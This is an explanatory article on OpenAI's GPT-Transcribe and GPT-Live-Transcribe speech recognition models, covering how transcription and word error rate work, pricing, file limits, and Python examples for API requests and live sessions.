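# OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe speech models

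## What OpenAI released, and how speech recognition works

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, released two speech recognition models, GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe, on 28 July 2026 (OpenAI, *Changelog*, 2026). Speech recognition, or transcription, turns recorded or live speech into text in the same language.

GPT-Transcribe is for finished recordings, such as interviews or meetings. GPT-Live-Transcribe is for speech that is still arriving from a microphone or phone call, and it returns text while the person is talking, which suits it to live captions. GPT-Transcribe can also work over a live connection, where the developer's program marks the end of each stretch of speech and requests a transcript of it. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026), a guide for developers who use its older models, recommends this arrangement for people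 who want higher accuracy and don't need continuous captions.

OpenAI offers both models to developers through its API, which lets a program send audio to OpenAI and receive text. It charges by the minute of audio. People who don't write software can use the models only through products that others have built on them. Microsoft also sells GPT-Transcribe through its Azure cloud service. Microsoft's listing, *gpt-transcribe*, has the version date 2026-07-28 and describes the model as "real-time", which could mislead buyers because OpenAI optimised GPT-Transcribe for completed audio.

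### What OpenAI claimed, and what the press added

OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe*, that both models "better understand context" and transcribe real-world audio more accurately across accents and languages. It singled out short phrases, numbers, specialised terminology and speech over loud background noise. It also said developers can improve live transcription by supplying a free-form description of the recording, keywords such as names and technical terms, the languages to expect, and the text of earlier turns (a turn is one completed stretch of live speech).

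The Colombian magazine Semana covered the release a day later and, in the subheading of *OpenAI busca revolucionar la transcripción de voz con GPT-Live-Transcribe y GPT-Transcribe* (2026), promised fewer errors caused by "palabras ambiguas" (ambiguous words). OpenAI's announcement mentions context, accents, short phrases, numbers, terminology and noise, but does not use that phrase.

It is reasonable to say that context helps the models with "ambiguous words", since listeners use context to resolve them, but OpenAI promised nothing that specific. Its announcement includes a score for how much a written description helps the live model on one benchmark, and error rates on two others, but no figure for errors on words that sound alike. Context probably does help with such words, but this is an inference, and anyone who buys the models for that purpose should test it.

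Semana's article also differs from OpenAI's documentation on which model automatically uses earlier transcripts as context. Semana says GPT-Live-Transcribe does this, but OpenAI's developer guide, *Transcription*, says GPT-Transcribe does it when running in a live session. The confusion is understandable, because the announcement mentions earlier turns under the heading of live audio without saying which model uses them automatically. The guide is more specific, so it is the better source for developers.

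According to the headline of The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor*, the model trails ElevenLabs, Google and Mistral on error rates. "More accurate" in OpenAI's announcement is therefore best read as more accurate than OpenAI's own earlier models.

### From sound to text

A microphone measures air pressure many thousands of times a second. Words are hard to find in the raw numbers, so a speech recogniser first converts them into a picture of which pitches are present at each moment. Whisper, the speech model that OpenAI published in 2022, is a useful example because its design is public. It takes 16,000 measurements a second and cuts the sound into overlapping 25-millisecond slices, one starting every 10 milliseconds. It then computes the energy in 80 bands of pitch for each slice, so 30 seconds of speech become a grid of 3,000 columns and 80 rows.

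One part of the neural network, the encoder, turns that grid into a sequence of numerical summaries. Each summary describes a moment of sound in the light of the sound around it. A second part, the decoder, writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At every step the decoder assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the audio and the text so far. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of these steps:

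P(text | audio) = P(w₁ | audio) × P(w₂ | w₁, audio) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, audio) × …

Here w₁ is the first token, w₂ the second, and so on. The software either picks a likely token at each step or keeps several candidate transcripts and chooses among them at the end. Other recognisers differ in the details. Unlike a file recogniser, a live recogniser may have to show a word before the speaker has said the later words that would have made clear which word it was.

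The formula has the audio in every term, but the preceding text is there too, and for some words the text has to do all the work. "Weight" and "wait" have the same pronunciation. No microphone and no finer grid can separate them, because there is no difference in the sound to find. An older way of writing the problem makes this plain:

P(text | audio) is proportional to P(audio | text) × P(text)

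The first factor on the right is how well the sound fits the words, and the second is how likely anyone is to say those words. "The nurse wrote down her weight" and "the nurse wrote down her wait" sound the same, so the first factor cancels and the choice depends only on the second. If the sentence with "weight" were 200 times as common in English (an invented figure), the odds would be 200 to 1 in its favour, and a recogniser that chose it would nearly always be right.

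If a patient on the phone says only one syllable, it could be an answer ("weight") or a request to hold on ("wait"). There are no neighbouring words to help tell them apart, which is one reason short phrases are hard to transcribe. A line of written context, such as a note that the call is about measurements for a medical chart, supplies some of the missing information. In the formula, the probability of the text given that description replaces P(text). The sound itself is still ambiguous, so a wrong description can just as easily lead to the wrong word.

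Spelling is a related problem with a different cause, which is that the sound of a name doesn't fully determine its spelling. Catherine, Kathryn and Katharine can all sound the same. A recogniser tends to choose the spelling that was most common in its training data, and if the name never appeared there, it will probably produce a familiar word that sounds similar. Codes are even harder. OpenAI's programming examples use the code "AC-42", and a recogniser can't tell from the sound of "A C forty-two" that the company writes it with a hyphen and digits, although the person who ordered the transcript knows this.

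These words may matter more than their number suggests. In *Contextual Earnings-22*, Durmus, Cen and colleagues (2026) note that accuracy has levelled off on academic tests, yet industrial tests and experience in high-stakes fields suggest that the problem is far from solved. They hypothesise that academic tests consist mostly of common vocabulary, which is relatively easy to recognise. Rare words, and words whose meaning depends on the setting, are harder, and getting them wrong makes a transcript disproportionately less useful. This explanation fits how accuracy is usually calculated rather well, though it is still a hypothesis and most of the researchers work at a company, Argmax.

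### Counting the errors

That measure is word error rate, or WER. A scorer lines up the transcript with a correct version of what the speaker said and counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions (S, a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (D, a missing word) and insertions (I, an added word). With N for the number of words actually spoken,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

A lower word error rate is better. Suppose a nurse says "please weigh the patient before the next dose at noon", which is ten words, and the transcript reads "please way the patients before next dose at noon". The transcript substitutes "way" for "weigh" and "patients" for "patient", so S = 2. It omits the second "the", so D = 1, and adds no words, so I = 0. The word error rate is (2 + 1 + 0) / 10, or 30%.

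Scoring software searches for the word alignment that gives the fewest errors. If it compared words only by position, the missing "the" would throw off everything after it, and the same transcript would show seven errors. The software usually also standardizes style beforehand, so that "10 mg" and "ten milligrams" count as the same thing. Two testers who standardize differently can get different error rates from identical transcripts.

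The error rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. If a caller says only "yes" and the transcript reads "yes it is", there are two insertions for one spoken word, so the rate is 200%. A rate computed on a handful of short utterances is a poor measure of accuracy.

A more serious weakness of word error rate is that it counts every error equally. In the nurse's sentence, the missing "the" is harmless, and any reader will correct "way". "Patients" is worse, since it could lead someone to weigh every patient on the ward. A transcript whose only error was "nine" in place of "noon" would have a word error rate of 10%, a third of the first transcript's, but it would give the wrong time for the dose. OpenAI advises developers not to rely on word error rate alone and to track the errors that matter to their application, such as those in medication names and order numbers.

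### From Whisper to the new models

OpenAI's line of speech recognisers began with Whisper, which the company released as open source in September 2022, so anyone can run it on their own computer. Mintlify's *Model card*, a copy of OpenAI's documentation, lists sizes from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Whisper transcribes speech in its original language and can also translate it into English. According to OpenAI's *Speech to text*, Whisper was for a long time the only recogniser behind the company's transcription service, under the name `whisper-1`. The later edition of *Speech to text* marks `whisper-1` as deprecated, with a final date of 26 February 2027.

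OpenAI next built a recogniser on a general language model, GPT-4o, which was then one of the main models behind ChatGPT. It released `gpt-4o-transcribe` and a smaller version in March 2025. At the launch, according to Neowin's *OpenAI announces next generation audio models to power voice agents*, OpenAI attributed the improvements over Whisper to reinforcement learning (training that rewards better outputs) and to extensive further training on varied, high-quality audio. The formula above shows fairly clearly why this approach is attractive, since a large language model is very good at estimating which sentences are likely.

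On 7 May 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-Whisper, which transcribes live speech as the speaker talks. OpenAI announced it with a voice assistant model and a translation model in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), but did not explain there how it relates to the Whisper of 2022. Less than twelve weeks later, GPT-Live-Transcribe replaced GPT-Realtime-Whisper as the recommended live model, and on the same day GPT-Transcribe replaced `gpt-4o-transcribe` for files.

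GPT-Live, without "Transcribe", is a separate model for voice conversation. It has powered ChatGPT Voice since 8 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). It can listen and speak at the same time, search the web and hand harder questions to other OpenAI models. GPT-Live-Transcribe only takes in audio, along with any written hints, and outputs text. The two models came out within three weeks of each other and have similar names, so it is easy to apply a review or safety claim about "GPT-Live" to the wrong one.

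### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has disclosed less about its speech models with each generation. For Whisper, it released the code and the trained networks, and described the training data in a paper (680,000 hours of audio with matching transcripts, collected from the internet). For the 2025 model, OpenAI's *GPT-4o Transcribe* page names the base model and gives 1 June 2024 as the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data stops. The pages for the new models, OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe* and *GPT-Live-Transcribe*, give prices, supported connections and a short description of purpose, but no base model, knowledge cutoff, or account of the architecture or training data.

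Both models have "GPT" in their names and accept free text alongside the audio, so it is a reasonable guess that they too were built from a language model.

The missing cutoff date matters more to most users than the architecture. A recogniser has not learned to favour the spelling of a drug or company that did not exist when its training data ended. A cutoff date would help users work out which recent names need a hint, but without one the cautious course is to treat every recent name as unfamiliar to the model. Published scores are also harder to judge because OpenAI has not described the training data, so outsiders can't check whether it includes recordings from a public test.

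OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to lock in a specific version of a model so that its behaviour stays the same. But for both GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe, it lists only one snapshot, which has the same name as the model and no date. If OpenAI updates either model under that name, users who need stable output have no older dated version to go back to.

GPT-Live has a system card, a document in which a developer reports how it tested a model for harmful behaviour before release. The card, OpenAI's *GPT-Live*, describes safety training, evaluations and safeguards specific to voice. Based on a search, OpenAI appears not to have published a card for GPT-Transcribe or GPT-Live-Transcribe, though this doesn't show that it skipped the testing. A transcriber has fewer ways to do harm than a model that holds conversations, but it can still do harm by making more errors with some accents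 than with others, or by producing words when no one is speaking. A system card would be the natural place to report how often that happens.

The closest thing to a public safety statement about these models is a general one from May, which predates both. In it, OpenAI wrote that it runs automatic classifiers over sessions in its Realtime API, its service for live use, and can halt conversations that break its rules on harmful content. GPT-Live-Transcribe runs through the same API. If the classifiers treat transcription like any other session, a court hearing or an emergency call with disturbing content could in principle lose its captions midway. OpenAI has not said whether or how often this happens.

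### Does ChatGPT's live dictation use these models?

Many people first saw OpenAI's live transcription in ChatGPT rather than through the API. On 18 November 2026 the company announced live dictation, which shows the words in the message box while the user is still speaking. Previously, ChatGPT transcribed a message only after recording all of it. OpenAI also removed the ten-minute limit on recordings and made the feature available on every plan, on phones, the web and the desktop app, according to Europa Press' *ChatGPT transcribe lo que dice el usuario a medida que habla* (2026).

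Nobody has confirmed which model runs ChatGPT's new dictation, though it may be GPT-Live-Transcribe, which OpenAI built for this job. Europa Press doesn't name the model. Neither does *ChatGPT Now Transcribes as You Talk* (Faisal, 2026), which adds that OpenAI called the new dictation faster and more reliable without publishing figures. Aubard (2026), in *Vous dictez dans ChatGPT ?*, checked OpenAI's help pages and found only that the audio goes to the company's "models".

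On 26 June, a month before the API release, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's dictation a new speech-to-text model, which it also didn't name. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) lists much the same improvements as the later announcement: better accuracy across languages and accents, in noisy places, and with combinations of letters and numbers. OpenAI reported a word error rate at least 10% lower than the previous dictation model's in the top languages it tested. The new model may have been an early version of GPT-Transcribe, but it could equally have been a separate model tuned for short messages. The live feature in November may run on yet another model.

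So a good or bad experience with ChatGPT's dictation is weak evidence about the API models. Even if both use the same model, the press accounts mention no way to enter keywords or a description of the recording in the dictation feature, and those inputs are much of what OpenAI is selling to developers.

ChatGPT keeps dictation recordings for as long as the conversation stays in the user's history, which matters to anyone who dictates confidential material. OpenAI normally deletes the audio within 30 days after the user deletes the conversation. Aubard lists exceptions for legal and security reasons, and for clips the user shared for training that OpenAI has already detached from the account. On personal accounts, OpenAI may train on dictation audio if the user chose to share it. Faisal warns that the broader data-sharing setting is on by default for those accounts, so the dictated text may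 be used for training even if the recording is not.

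## Choosing a model and transcribing a recording

The choice of model depends mostly on when someone needs to read the text. GPT-Transcribe is the model for a finished recording, but it produces no text until it has a complete stretch of audio, so people who have to read along while the speaker is talking need GPT-Live-Transcribe.

GPT-Transcribe can also run over a live connection, which suits live speech that doesn't need to appear as text until the speaker finishes. For example, a warehouse worker dictating an order number doesn't need to see the first digit before saying the last. When the worker stops talking, the program sends a commit, which signals that the turn is complete, and the model then transcribes the turn.

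OpenAI's advice on when to use committed turns is somewhat inconsistent. Its July migration guide recommends them for higher accuracy. *Realtime transcription*, its guide to live use, reserves them for programs that need transcription to start after a commit or need to know which languages the model detected. Anyone choosing committed turns only for accuracy should first test how much they improve it on their own audio.

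GPT-Live-Transcribe doesn't accept uploaded files because OpenAI supports it only in live transcription sessions. A developer could play an existing recording into a session as if it were live, but this would cost nearly four times as much as using GPT-Transcribe, and the lower delay has little benefit for a recording.

### Streamed text and live audio

"Streaming" can refer to audio going in or text coming out, which OpenAI treats as "separate decisions". A program can upload a finished recording and receive the transcript piece by piece as the model processes it. With committed turns, it can instead send audio continuously and receive no text until the commit.

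A developer who misses this distinction may turn on streaming for a file request and expect live captions. The request needs a finished file, so the text of a 40-minute lecture would start to appear only after the lecture ended.

Streaming a file's transcript is useful when someone is waiting to read it. The Decoder reported that GPT-Transcribe processes files about 34 times faster than real time, so a 90-minute meeting takes roughly two minutes and 40 seconds. With streaming, the reader can start reading almost at once. Streaming adds unnecessary code when a program is transcribing an archive overnight.

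### What each model accepts and returns

Both models take written context in the same three fields: `keywords`, `languages` and `prompt`, which holds the description. They differ more in what they return and how a program connects to them.

| | GPT-Transcribe, finished file | GPT-Live-Transcribe, continuous speech | GPT-Transcribe, committed turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context fields | `prompt`, `keywords`, `languages` | `prompt`, `keywords`, `languages` | `prompt`, `keywords`, `languages` |
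| Partial text | Yes, if the program requests it | Yes, during speech | Yes, but only after the commit |
| Detected languages | Yes | No | Yes |
| Word timestamps | No | No | None documented |
| Speaker labels | No | No | No |
| Confidence scores | No | No | None documented |
| Delay setting | No | Yes, five levels | None documented |
| Connection | File upload | WebSocket or WebRTC | WebSocket only |
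| Price per minute | $0.0045 | $0.017 | $0.0045 |

A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. Web browsers use WebRTC for audio and video calls, so it suits a program that takes sound directly from a visitor's microphone.

Some buyers may choose a different model because the new ones lack timestamps, speaker labels and confidence scores. Subtitles need timestamps, and meeting minutes usually need speakers' names. OpenAI's older models supply these outputs, but the company will shut them down on 26 February 2027, and the replacements take extra work.

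GPT-Transcribe doesn't return confidence scores, which OpenAI offers only for `gpt-4o-transcribe` and its smaller version. *Create transcription*, OpenAI's reference page for file requests, includes an example in which `gpt-4o-transcribe` returns the log probability of each token in a sentence about a sore knee. The opening "Hey" has a score of −1.04, or a probability of about 35%, while "knee" is above 99.9%. An editor could use these scores to go straight to the doubtful words, but would have to check a GPT-Transcribe file without them.

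### What transcription costs

A thousand hours of audio is 60,000 minutes. At the two listed prices that comes to:

GPT-Transcribe: 60,000 × $0.0045 = $270

GPT-Live-Transcribe: 60,000 × $0.017 = $1,020

The extra $750 buys text that appears while the person is speaking, a setting that controls how long the model waits before showing it, and the option of connecting over WebRTC. It doesn't seem to buy a more accurate transcript, since OpenAI recommends GPT-Transcribe for accuracy. OpenAI lists a single per-minute price for GPT-Transcribe, so committed turns should cost the same as files. If so, a voice form that can wait for the end of each sentence would cost about a quarter as much as one that shows every word immediately.

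The price difference hardly matters for small jobs. Ten hours of interviews cost $2.70 with GPT-Transcribe and $10.20 with GPT-Live-Transcribe. Price matters more for call centres and for microphones that stay on all day. Eight hours of continuous audio costs $8.16 with the live model, so a program that sends silence along with speech could waste a fair amount of money across a few hundred rooms.

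GPT-Transcribe's price depends only on the length of the audio, whereas OpenAI prices the older `gpt-4o-transcribe` by tokens, at $2.50 per million for input and $10 per million for output, and doesn't give a price per minute. When the older model launched, Neowin reported that it cost about 0.6 cents a minute, or $360 for a thousand hours. GPT-Transcribe is 25% cheaper than that, and The Decoder reported the same reduction. The comparison is approximate because `gpt-4o-transcribe` costs more per minute when people talk fast and produce more text.

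Switching from the smaller `gpt-4o-mini-transcribe` to GPT-Transcribe will raise users' bills by half. The smaller model cost about 0.3 cents a minute at launch, or $180 for a thousand hours. The live price is still $0.017 a minute, which is what OpenAI's *GPT-Realtime-Whisper* lists for the previous live model.

As of 23 November 2026, OpenAI's main pricing page listed GPT-Live-Transcribe at $0.017 per minute. It did not list GPT-Transcribe, whose price of $0.0045 per minute is on the model's own page. Organisations that must keep their data in a particular region also face a 10% surcharge on models released since 5 March 2026. Both transcription models were released after that date, so if the surcharge applies to them as usual, transcribing a thousand hours would cost $297 with GPT-Transcribe or $1,122 with GPT-Live-Transcribe.

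### Preparing the file

The API accepts FLAC, MP3, MP4, MPEG, MPGA, M4A, OGG, WAV and WebM files, which covers most phone and computer recordings. Developers have to upload the file itself because the API doesn't accept links, according to OpenAI's *Audio API FAQ*. The file name should end in the right extension, such as `.mp3`. Programs that send audio straight from memory sometimes omit the name, and then the server may not be able to identify the format.

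The next obstacle is size. OpenAI limits each file to 25 MB, and how much speech fits into that depends on the format. Suppose the meeting is an uncompressed WAV file with one channel, 24,000 measurements a second and 16 bits (2 bytes) for each measurement. Every second takes 48,000 bytes, so the limit arrives after:

25,000,000 / 48,000 ≈ 521 seconds, or about 8.7 minutes

An MP3 at 64 kilobits a second takes only 8,000 bytes a second:

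25,000,000 / 8,000 = 3,125 seconds, or about 52 minutes

Recording in stereo halves the length of uncompressed sound that fits within the file size limit. An MP4 of a video call at 2 megabits a second reaches the limit in 100 seconds. Extracting the sound first avoids this problem, and nothing useful is lost because a speech recogniser doesn't need the pictures.

So it makes sense to compress a recording before splitting it. The 90-minute meeting is about 259 MB as a WAV file and needs at least eleven pieces, but as a 64-kilobit MP3 it is about 43 MB and needs two. The free tool ffmpeg makes the smaller, single-channel version with the command `ffmpeg -i meeting.wav -ac 1 -b:a 64k meeting.mp3`. MP3 compression discards some detail, so if the speech is faint or noisy, it is worth comparing a few minutes of both versions. FLAC keeps all the detail but saves much less space.

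Staying slightly under the limit is wise. OpenAI's help page gives the old `whisper-1` limit as 25 MiB (about 26.2 million bytes), whereas the current guide says 25 MB. One of OpenAI's code samples stops at 24 million bytes to leave some room, which is enough for 50 minutes of the MP3 or eight minutes and 20 seconds of the WAV.

There may also be a limit on recording length. A user in *GPT4.0-Transcribe*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reported that `gpt-4o-transcribe` rejected a 53-minute recording, which the user had compressed to reduce its file size. The error message gave a maximum of 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-Transcribe mention only the size limit, so the new model may have no such cap, or the company may not have documented it. Developers planning a system around 50-minute files can test this first by sending one and checking that the transcript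 runs to the end of the recording. If the API rejects the file, splitting recordings into pieces of under 25 minutes is a sensible fallback, and the example meeting would then need four pieces.

### Splitting a long recording

OpenAI advises against cutting a recording in the middle of a sentence, because the model loses context and accuracy can suffer. The resulting errors are hard to spot because the requests still succeed, with no error message. For example, if the sentence "The nurse wrote down her weight before lunch" is cut after "her", the second file begins with a syllable that could be "weight" or "wait", and the words that would settle it are in the first file. The joined transcript might read "The nurse wrote down her. Wait before lunch", in which the second sentence is grammatical but wrong. A cut inside a word or a number can do more damage, since neither file contains the whole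 sound.

This damage appears at the joins, where a full stop after a word like "her", an unexpected capital letter, or a repeated or missing word suggests a bad cut. Cutting during a pause avoids this, and ffmpeg can find pauses by searching for silence.

Some of OpenAI's sample code needs changing before it will do this job. Several of the samples save only the first ten minutes of a recording, even if the cut falls mid-sentence, and leave the developer to handle the rest. Ten minutes of audio in the WAV format above also takes up 28.8 MB, which is over the upload limit. One sample has a comment about this, but a developer who copies another may not find out until an upload fails.

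The API also has a `chunking_strategy` option, which makes the server split the audio at points chosen by detecting speech. Without it, the server treats the audio as a single block. The server splits the file after the upload, so the 25 MB limit still applies to the whole file.

When a recording is split into pieces, a program can put the last few sentences of one transcript in the `prompt` for the next piece, which OpenAI lists as a use of the field. This restores some of the context lost in the split, but the program must then process the pieces in order instead of all at once, and a misspelt name in the first piece may spread to the rest. The program should also number the pieces, because transcripts without timestamps are hard to put back in order.

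### Sending the request

A program sends each piece to the address `/v1/audio/transcriptions` with the name of the model. In Python, a request with all three context fields looks like this:

```python
from openai import OpenAI

client = OpenAI()

with open("meeting-part-1.mp3", "rb") as recording:
    result = client.audio.transcriptions.create(
        file=recording,
        model="gpt-transcribe",
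        response_format="json",
        prompt="A hospital board discusses its budget.",
        extra_body={
            "keywords": ["Kathryn Oduya"],
            "languages": ["en", "es"],
        },
    )

print(result.text)
```

Only the file and the model name are essential, and the simplest sensible test is to leave the context out at first.

OpenAI's earlier models accept one language, in a field called `language`, so older programs often contain the line `language="en"`. GPT-Transcribe uses `languages` instead. OpenAI tells developers not to send both fields, which can happen if someone adds the new one without deleting the old one. The company doesn't say what happens if a program sends both. The server will most likely reject the request as invalid, with status code 400, but it might ignore one of the fields instead. A developer who sees a 400 error soon after adding language hints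 can check the program for the old field.

The API can also reject a request because of its language codes. It accepts two-letter codes such as `en` and some three-letter ones such as `yue` for Cantonese. The only regional codes OpenAI lists are for Chinese, such as `zh-tw`, so a code like `en-GB`, which phones and browsers commonly supply, will probably fail. The API also rejects the whole request if a keyword contains a line break or an angle bracket, or if the prompt is too long.

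Another common mistake is to request an output format that the model doesn't support. Whisper can return subtitle files (`srt` and `vtt`) and a detailed format with timestamps (`verbose_json`), but OpenAI warns that GPT-Transcribe returns JSON, a plain-text format that programs can read easily. In *Create Transcription*, a support thread for the app-building platform Backendless, Kennedy posted the error from a `verbose_json` request to `gpt-4o-mini-transcribe`. It had status code 400 and the code `unsupported_value`, and it listed `json` and `text` as alternatives. Backendless had chosen the format, and Kennedy couldn't see how to change it. GPT-Transcribe will probably return a similar error, and people who use OpenAI's models through another company's product may run into the same problem when that company switches models.

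### Reading the result

If the program sets `stream` to true, the transcript arrives as a series of events. Each `transcript.text.delta` event contains the next piece of text, and a final `transcript.text.done` event contains the complete transcript. The program can display the pieces as they arrive, but it should save the text from the final event. If the connection drops halfway, the text received so far can look like a finished transcript, and a missing final event is the clearest sign that it isn't. The old `whisper-1` ignores `stream`, so a program written for it won't have code to handle these events.

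Without streaming, the program receives one JSON response, with the transcript in `text` and the detected languages in `languages`. The response may also include a `usage` field, which gives the number of seconds for models that OpenAI bills by duration and can be used to check the invoice. For the two halves of the 90-minute meeting, the total should be 5,400 seconds, which costs about 41 cents.

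The model predicts the detected languages itself rather than copying them from the hints, so the field is a useful check on those hints. If the request listed English and Spanish and the response lists only English, either nobody spoke Spanish or the model missed it. A program can also use the field to send a French voicemail to someone who reads French. The field is less useful for mixed recordings because each entry contains only a language code. A response with `en` and `fr` doesn't show which sentences were in French or how many there were.

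An empty list means that the model couldn't reliably predict the language. A clip that contains only a surname, for example, could be in almost any language. The transcript may still be good, and OpenAI warns developers not to conclude from an empty list that the request failed or that nobody spoke.

A program that reads the first entry in `result.languages` without checking whether the list is empty will crash even when the transcription succeeded. If the program treats an empty list as a failure and retries, the user will be charged twice for the same audio and may well get the same result. This second mistake is easy to make in Python, which treats an empty list as false, so `if not result.languages` can't distinguish an empty list from a missing one. It is safer to judge success by whether the request returned without an error, and to mark the language as unknown when the list is empty.

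## Transcribing live speech

Transcribing a file takes one request and one response. In a live session with GPT-Live-Transcribe, the program and the server exchange short JSON messages, which OpenAI calls events, over a connection that stays open. The program also has to decide when each turn ends and keep the transcripts in order, which isn't necessary with a single file.

### From connection to final text

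A program on a server connects by WebSocket to `/v1/realtime?intent=transcription` on OpenAI's API, using its normal API key. OpenAI's general WebSocket instructions put a model name in this address. A developer who copies them will get an error, because the connection opens as a voice assistant session, which OpenAI warns doesn't accept the transcription settings.

The program's first message sets up the session. In Python, a developer can build it in parts, and `json.dumps` turns `None` into the `null` that the server expects:

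```python
import json

sound = {"rate": 24000, "type": "audio/pcm"}
recogniser = {"delay": "low", "model": "gpt-live-transcribe"}
settings = {
    "turn_detection": None,
    "transcription": recogniser,
    "format": sound,
}

connection.send(json.dumps({
    "session": {"audio": {"input": settings}, "type": "transcription"},
    "type": "session.update",
}))
```

Any written context goes beside `model` and `delay`. The program can send another `session.update` later to change the transcription settings without reconnecting.

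The format `audio/pcm` is uncompressed sound, which at this rate takes 48,000 bytes a second for one channel. The program splits the sound into small chunks, converts each one to base64, a way of writing binary data as plain text, and sends it in an `input_audio_buffer.append` event. One of OpenAI's samples uses chunks of 9,600 bytes, or a fifth of a second. Smaller chunks suit captions better because the program has to record a whole chunk before sending it. *Benchmarking STT for Voice Agents*, a comparison of ten older services by the voice-software company Daily, used 20-millisecond chunks, which would be 960 bytes here.

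The audio's actual sample rate has to match the stated rate. Many speech programs record 16,000 samples a second, and if one of them labels its audio as 24,000, the server will process the speech as one and a half times as fast and higher in pitch. Raw PCM doesn't include its sample rate, so the likely result is a bad transcript with no error message.

While the person speaks, the server sends `conversation.item.input_audio_transcription.delta` events, each with a piece of partial text. When the turn ends, the program sends `input_audio_buffer.commit`, and the server replies with a `completed` event that contains the whole transcript of that turn. The program should replace the partial text with this transcript, because appending it would show every sentence twice.

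OpenAI tells developers to plan for later deltas that correct earlier text. But a delta event contains only text and its turn's identifier, so it has no field that specifies which earlier words to change. The safest design is to show partial text as provisional, perhaps in grey, and not to store or act on it until the final version arrives.

OpenAI's sample Go program needs changes before it can be used for captions. It sends a whole turn and commits it before reading any events, then skips partial text that arrived before the server confirmed the commit. Viewers would see nothing until the speaker had finished. A caption program has to send audio and read events at the same time.

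### Keeping the turns in order

Final transcripts of different turns may not arrive in the order people spoke. OpenAI doesn't guarantee the order or explain why, but the server probably processes several turns at once, so the transcript of a one-word answer can arrive before that of the long question preceding it.

Suppose two nurses discuss a patient and the program commits four turns:

| Identifier | Words spoken | Arrival of final transcript |
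|---|---|---|
| `item_001` | Is she allergic to penicillin? | Second |
| `item_002` | No. | First |
| `item_003` | Has she taken it before? | Fourth |
| `item_004` | Yes. | Third |

A program that prints each transcript as it arrives will write: "No. Is she allergic to penicillin? Yes. Has she taken it before?" Every word is correct, so a tester who scored each turn separately would find no errors, but the record now suggests that the patient is allergic.

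The item identifier prevents this. The server confirms each commit with an `input_audio_buffer.committed` event that includes an `item_id`, and the partial and final text for that turn have the same identifier. The program can keep a list of identifiers in the order of the commits and file the text under them:

```python
order, partial, final = [], {}, {}

def handle(event):
    kind = event["type"]
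    item = event.get("item_id")
    if kind == "input_audio_buffer.committed":
        order.append(item)
    elif kind.endswith("input_audio_transcription.delta"):
        partial[item] = partial.get(item, "") + event["delta"]
    elif kind.endswith("input_audio_transcription.completed"):
        final[item] = event["transcript"]
    elif kind.endswith("input_audio_transcription.failed"):
        final[item] = "[not transcribed]"

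def transcript():
    unfinished = [i for i in partial if i not in order]
    return [final.get(i, partial.get(i, "")) for i in order + unfinished]
```

The last function puts the turn still in progress at the bottom and uses final text wherever it exists. The `failed` event also matters because if the server couldn't transcribe "No" and the program ignored the failure, the next answer would appear to belong to the wrong question. OpenAI's *Realtime*, the reference page for these events, also lists a `previous_item_id` field in the event that announces a new item, which a program can use to check the order.

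### Deciding when someone has stopped speaking

With some models, OpenAI's server can use voice activity detection (VAD) to end a turn automatically, either when it detects silence (`server_vad`) or when it estimates from the words that the speaker has finished (`semantic_vad`). GPT-Live-Transcribe supports neither, so the program must set `turn_detection` to null or omit it, and must control when to commit. Code adapted from a voice assistant may well rely on automatic detection, so developers should check this setting first.

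The simplest rule, committing every four seconds, works badly. At 150 words a minute, four seconds hold about ten words, and fluent speakers leave hardly any silence between them. The timer therefore splits sentences and sometimes words. If it cuts "fifteen" in half, the model may transcribe "fif" as a word that nobody said. If nobody speaks for four seconds, the program commits silence and gets an empty transcript. A longer timer makes fewer cuts, but they can still split sentences and words, and the final text is delayed.

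Splitting a sentence across turns may reduce accuracy more with GPT-Live-Transcribe than with GPT-Transcribe, which automatically uses earlier turns as context. The live model may transcribe the second half of a sentence without using the first half as context.

A better rule uses loudness. For a chunk with n measurements x₁ to xₙ, the usual formula is the root mean square:

loudness = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

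Squaring stops the positive and negative halves of a sound wave from cancelling out. The program treats a chunk above a chosen threshold as speech, and it commits the turn once the sound has stayed below the threshold for long enough:

```python
import numpy as np

THRESHOLD = 500   # example; depends on microphone and room
QUIET_MS = 800    # how much quiet ends a turn

speaking = False
quiet_ms = 0

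for chunk in microphone_chunks():   # 20 ms of sound each
    send_append(chunk)
    samples = np.frombuffer(chunk, dtype="<i2").astype(float)
    loudness = np.sqrt(np.mean(samples ** 2))

    if loudness > THRESHOLD:
        speaking = True
        quiet_ms = 0
    elif speaking:
        quiet_ms += 20
        if quiet_ms >= QUIET_MS:
            send_commit()
            speaking = False
            quiet_ms = 0
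```

The developer has to write the three functions for the microphone, the append event and the commit. The variable `speaking` prevents the empty transcripts, since the program commits a turn only after detecting sound. A few seconds of recording in the empty room will give a sensible threshold.

This version still counts a slammed door as speech, which a developer can fix by requiring about 100 milliseconds of loud sound before a turn begins. A noisy fan can keep the loudness above the threshold, so the program also needs a maximum turn length. The program also sends the silence between turns, which may cost money. A program that holds the silence back should keep the last 300 milliseconds or so and send them with the next turn, because the soft "f" at the start of "five" may fall below the threshold.

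Loudness doesn't distinguish a voice from a cough or a passing lorry, so a trained speech detector is probably worth the extra work in noisy places. Daily used one called Silero VAD, and the testing company Artificial Analysis uses it too, according to its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*.

Whichever detector is used, the developer still has to choose how much silence ends a turn. A limit that is too short cuts people off while they think, and one that is too long keeps them waiting for a reply. The consultancy Codebridge put a 680-millisecond pause in the middle of a sentence, about as long as someone takes to glance at a calendar, and played it to voice agents built on technology from OpenAI, Google, Deepgram, ElevenLabs and LiveKit. In more than 65 attempts, none of them handled it cleanly. The test covered only one pause in one sentence and did not include GPT-Live-Transcribe,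 but it is a good reason to distrust very short limits. The 800-millisecond limit in the code would not end the turn during that pause.

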